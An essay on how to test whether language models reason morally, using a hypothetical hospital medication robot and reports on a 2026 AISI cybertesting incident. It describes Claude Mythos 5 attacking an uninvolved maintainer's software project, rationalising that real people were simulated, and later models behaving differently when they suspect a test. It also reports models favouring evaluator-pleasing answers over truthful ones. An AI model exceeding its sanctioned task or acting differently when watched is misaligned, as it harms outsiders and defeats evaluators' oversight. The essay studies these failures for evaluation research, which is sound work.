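A language model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding, which Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, call the facsimile problem. The model may have seen the standard cases in training, together with what philosophers wrote about them. Examiners therefore can't safely assume that a model that reasons well about a case has understood something, as they usually can with a student who reasons well about an unfamiliar case.

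Training on people's preferences can make the problem worse. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that this has led some models to favour answers that appeal to evaluators over truthful ones. If similar evaluators then mark a model's moral reasoning, a high mark may show only that the model has learned to give answers they like.

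How a robot reaches its decisions matters even to a hospital that cares only about results. A robot that withholds penicillin because of the patient's allergy will probably also withhold it from the next allergic patient. One that has only learnt to imitate careful answers may do well on every textbook case but fail on an order unlike any of them. Haas and colleagues therefore consider evidence of competence critical for predicting what a model will do.

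They recommend a mixture of adversarial tests, which try to make an imitation break down, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence. According to UAB Reporter, a publication of the university where one of the co-authors works, testers need questions that models have not seen, such as one about the strange family relationships that artificial insemination could create. They should also repeat each question in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply.

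The tests should also change morally relevant and irrelevant facts separately, as an engineer can when replaying the medication robot's orders. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

Haas and colleagues also consider moral pluralism. Norms differ between cultures, so a model used worldwide may need different tests in different places. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a related difficulty: one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. It might give an excellent utilitarian argument for moving a patient out of intensive care today and an excellent Kantian argument against it tomorrow. A marker who saw only one of these answers could give it full marks, even though a hospital could not rely on a model that gave both.

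Several recent evaluations try to assess more than the final verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that highlight the moral features of each scenario in advance, mark only the verdict, and do too little to check whether a model notices that it needs more information. They assess whether models identify the relevant features, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise gaps in what they know. Recognising gaps is especially important on a ward. If a chart omits a child's weight, the robot should ask for it before releasing or refusing the drug. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also argue for shifting the focus from verdicts to how reasonable and consistent a model's reasoning is.

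Researchers disagree about how well current models do. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether eight models could pick out morally relevant features despite added irrelevant material. The additions affected the number of features the models listed more than the moral content of the lists, which the paper treats as grounds for optimism. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that agents built on language models still lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. It proposes judging competence by structural conditions instead of by comparison with human answers.

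A model could list the relevant features correctly in writing and then ignore them when it had a task to finish.

### What Claude Mythos 5 said and did

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access but lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

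During that run, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really took them for characters, its mistake was about a fact, like that of a nurse who relies on a wrong chart. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work up to just before the attack and added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model carry on in a simulation with no internet access or asked it about the situation, with 25 trials for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16.

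With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

In this experiment, the prohibition had a large effect on the model's behaviour, but the researchers detected no effect from the facts that made the attack wrong. A tester who included the prohibition in every trial might have concluded that the model usually respects other people. A measure of moral competence should distinguish between avoiding harm because someone has forbidden it and avoiding harm because a real person would suffer.

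Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning was motivated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers, and all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made it acceptable to continue.

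A test that only asked questions would often have rated Mythos 5 well. The questions were about the same situation the model was in, so an unrepresentative choice of case does not explain the gap between its answers and its behaviour. The gap may exist because training affected the model's answers to direct questions more than its behaviour on long, difficult tasks, but the researchers could not test this without details of the training.

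A question about harm also draws attention to the harm, whereas someone at work has to notice it unprompted and let it affect what they do. In the runs where the models in the study attacked, they had explicitly considered real-world harm only 11 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Semler's account of responsiveness to moral reasons requires both noticing the harm and acting on it, and a written examination can easily fail to test either.

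Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Small changes in a question can therefore change how inconsistent a model appears.

The test reveals poor moral performance, but it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 is a moral agent. A pharmacist who says that poisoning people is wrong and then poisons someone is still a moral agent, and a guilty one. The same inconsistency in a model would make it a bad moral agent if it met the other conditions for moral agency, and would be a dangerous fault in a product if it didn't.

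### Recognising a test

Scoring conduct has its own weakness, because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios in which the models could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of the attack in 60 per cent of runs. The rate was 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5, another later Anthropic model.

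The later models may have better values, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the task was a test of alignment, or whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility during only 2 per cent of runs, but it identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

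Tests can also exaggerate misconduct, because a model that believes everything around it is simulated may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted the final stage in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. The researchers still recommend treating misconduct in simulations as important evidence, because models in real incidents have also said, wrongly, that their targets were simulated.

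Identical scores can also have different explanations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero. In Opus 5.5's written reasoning, the main reason for not attacking was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5's reasons were mostly practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the obstacles were smaller. The researchers caution, however, that written reasoning may not faithfully reflect why a model acts as it does.

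A hospital could reduce the problem by mixing test orders into the medication robot's ordinary work, with a pharmacist ready to intercept any drug dispensed for a test order before it reached a patient. It could label half of the test orders as tests. If the robot were more careful with the labelled ones, the hospital would know not to trust the robot's scores from an announced inspection. Equal care would be weaker evidence that those scores could be trusted, because the robot might have recognised the unlabelled orders as tests too.

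### A worked score for the hospital robot

Suppose the hospital prepares 100 pairs of orders that differ in one morally relevant fact. In one pair, for example, the patient's kidneys are healthy in the first order and failing in the second. The hospital chooses each fact so that the right action differs between the two orders. A further 100 pairs differ only in something irrelevant, such as the nurse's name or the day of the week. The robot changes its action in 82 of the relevant pairs and 30 of the irrelevant ones. These figures are invented. The score, *D*, is the difference between the two rates:

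$$D=\frac{82}{100}-\frac{30}{100}=0.52$$

The robot is therefore 52 percentage points more likely to change its action when a relevant fact changes than when an irrelevant one does. This difference is its score. It would score zero if it never changed its action or changed it equally often in both sets. A robot that changed its action every time a relevant fact changed, and never when an irrelevant one did, would score 100. The score measures how selectively the robot's actions depend on moral considerations in these cases, without assuming anything about its mind.

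If the pairs are independent, the score has a standard error of about 6 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{100}+\frac{0.30\times0.70}{100}}\approx0.06$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 64 points, so the hospital should not choose a robot that scored 58 over this one on the basis of that score alone.

The hospital should also publish both rates. A robot that changed its action in 52 relevant pairs and no irrelevant ones would have the same score as one that changed it in all 100 relevant pairs and 48 irrelevant ones. The first would miss almost half of the facts that matter, while the second would catch them all but often let a nurse's name affect a patient's treatment.

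Some of the 30 irrelevant changes may be random, which the hospital can check by entering the same orders twice. If the robot also changes its action in 28 of 100 identical pairs, it is erratic but probably not influenced by names. If its action never changes between identical orders, the names or days are influencing it.

A robot can change its action when the facts change and still act wrongly. If the test only counted changes, a robot that gave a drug to patients with failing kidneys and withheld it from those with healthy kidneys would get full credit for those pairs. The hospital therefore also has to mark whether each action is right. To do that, it must decide which facts are relevant. Staff may disagree about some of them, such as whether a patient's age should affect who gets a scarce drug, and the score will depend on whose answer the hospital adopts.

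The hospital can also compare the robot's conduct with what it says. Suppose that, when asked separately, the robot correctly explains why the fact matters in 97 of the 100 relevant pairs. Since it changed its action in only 82, it could explain the moral difference but did not act on it in at least 15 pairs. More training in explaining moral differences would probably not correct those errors.

A high score would be good evidence that the robot responds to the reasons the hospital tested, and some philosophers regard responding to reasons as part of free will. It would not show whether the robot understands those reasons in the way Semler requires, or whether anything matters to it, as Véliz requires. It also would not show that the robot deserves blame for its mistakes.

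The average can also hide a dangerous pattern. Of the 18 relevant changes the robot missed, 15 might involve failing kidneys. The hospital would then have good reason to keep the robot off the kidney ward, even if it let the robot work everywhere else.
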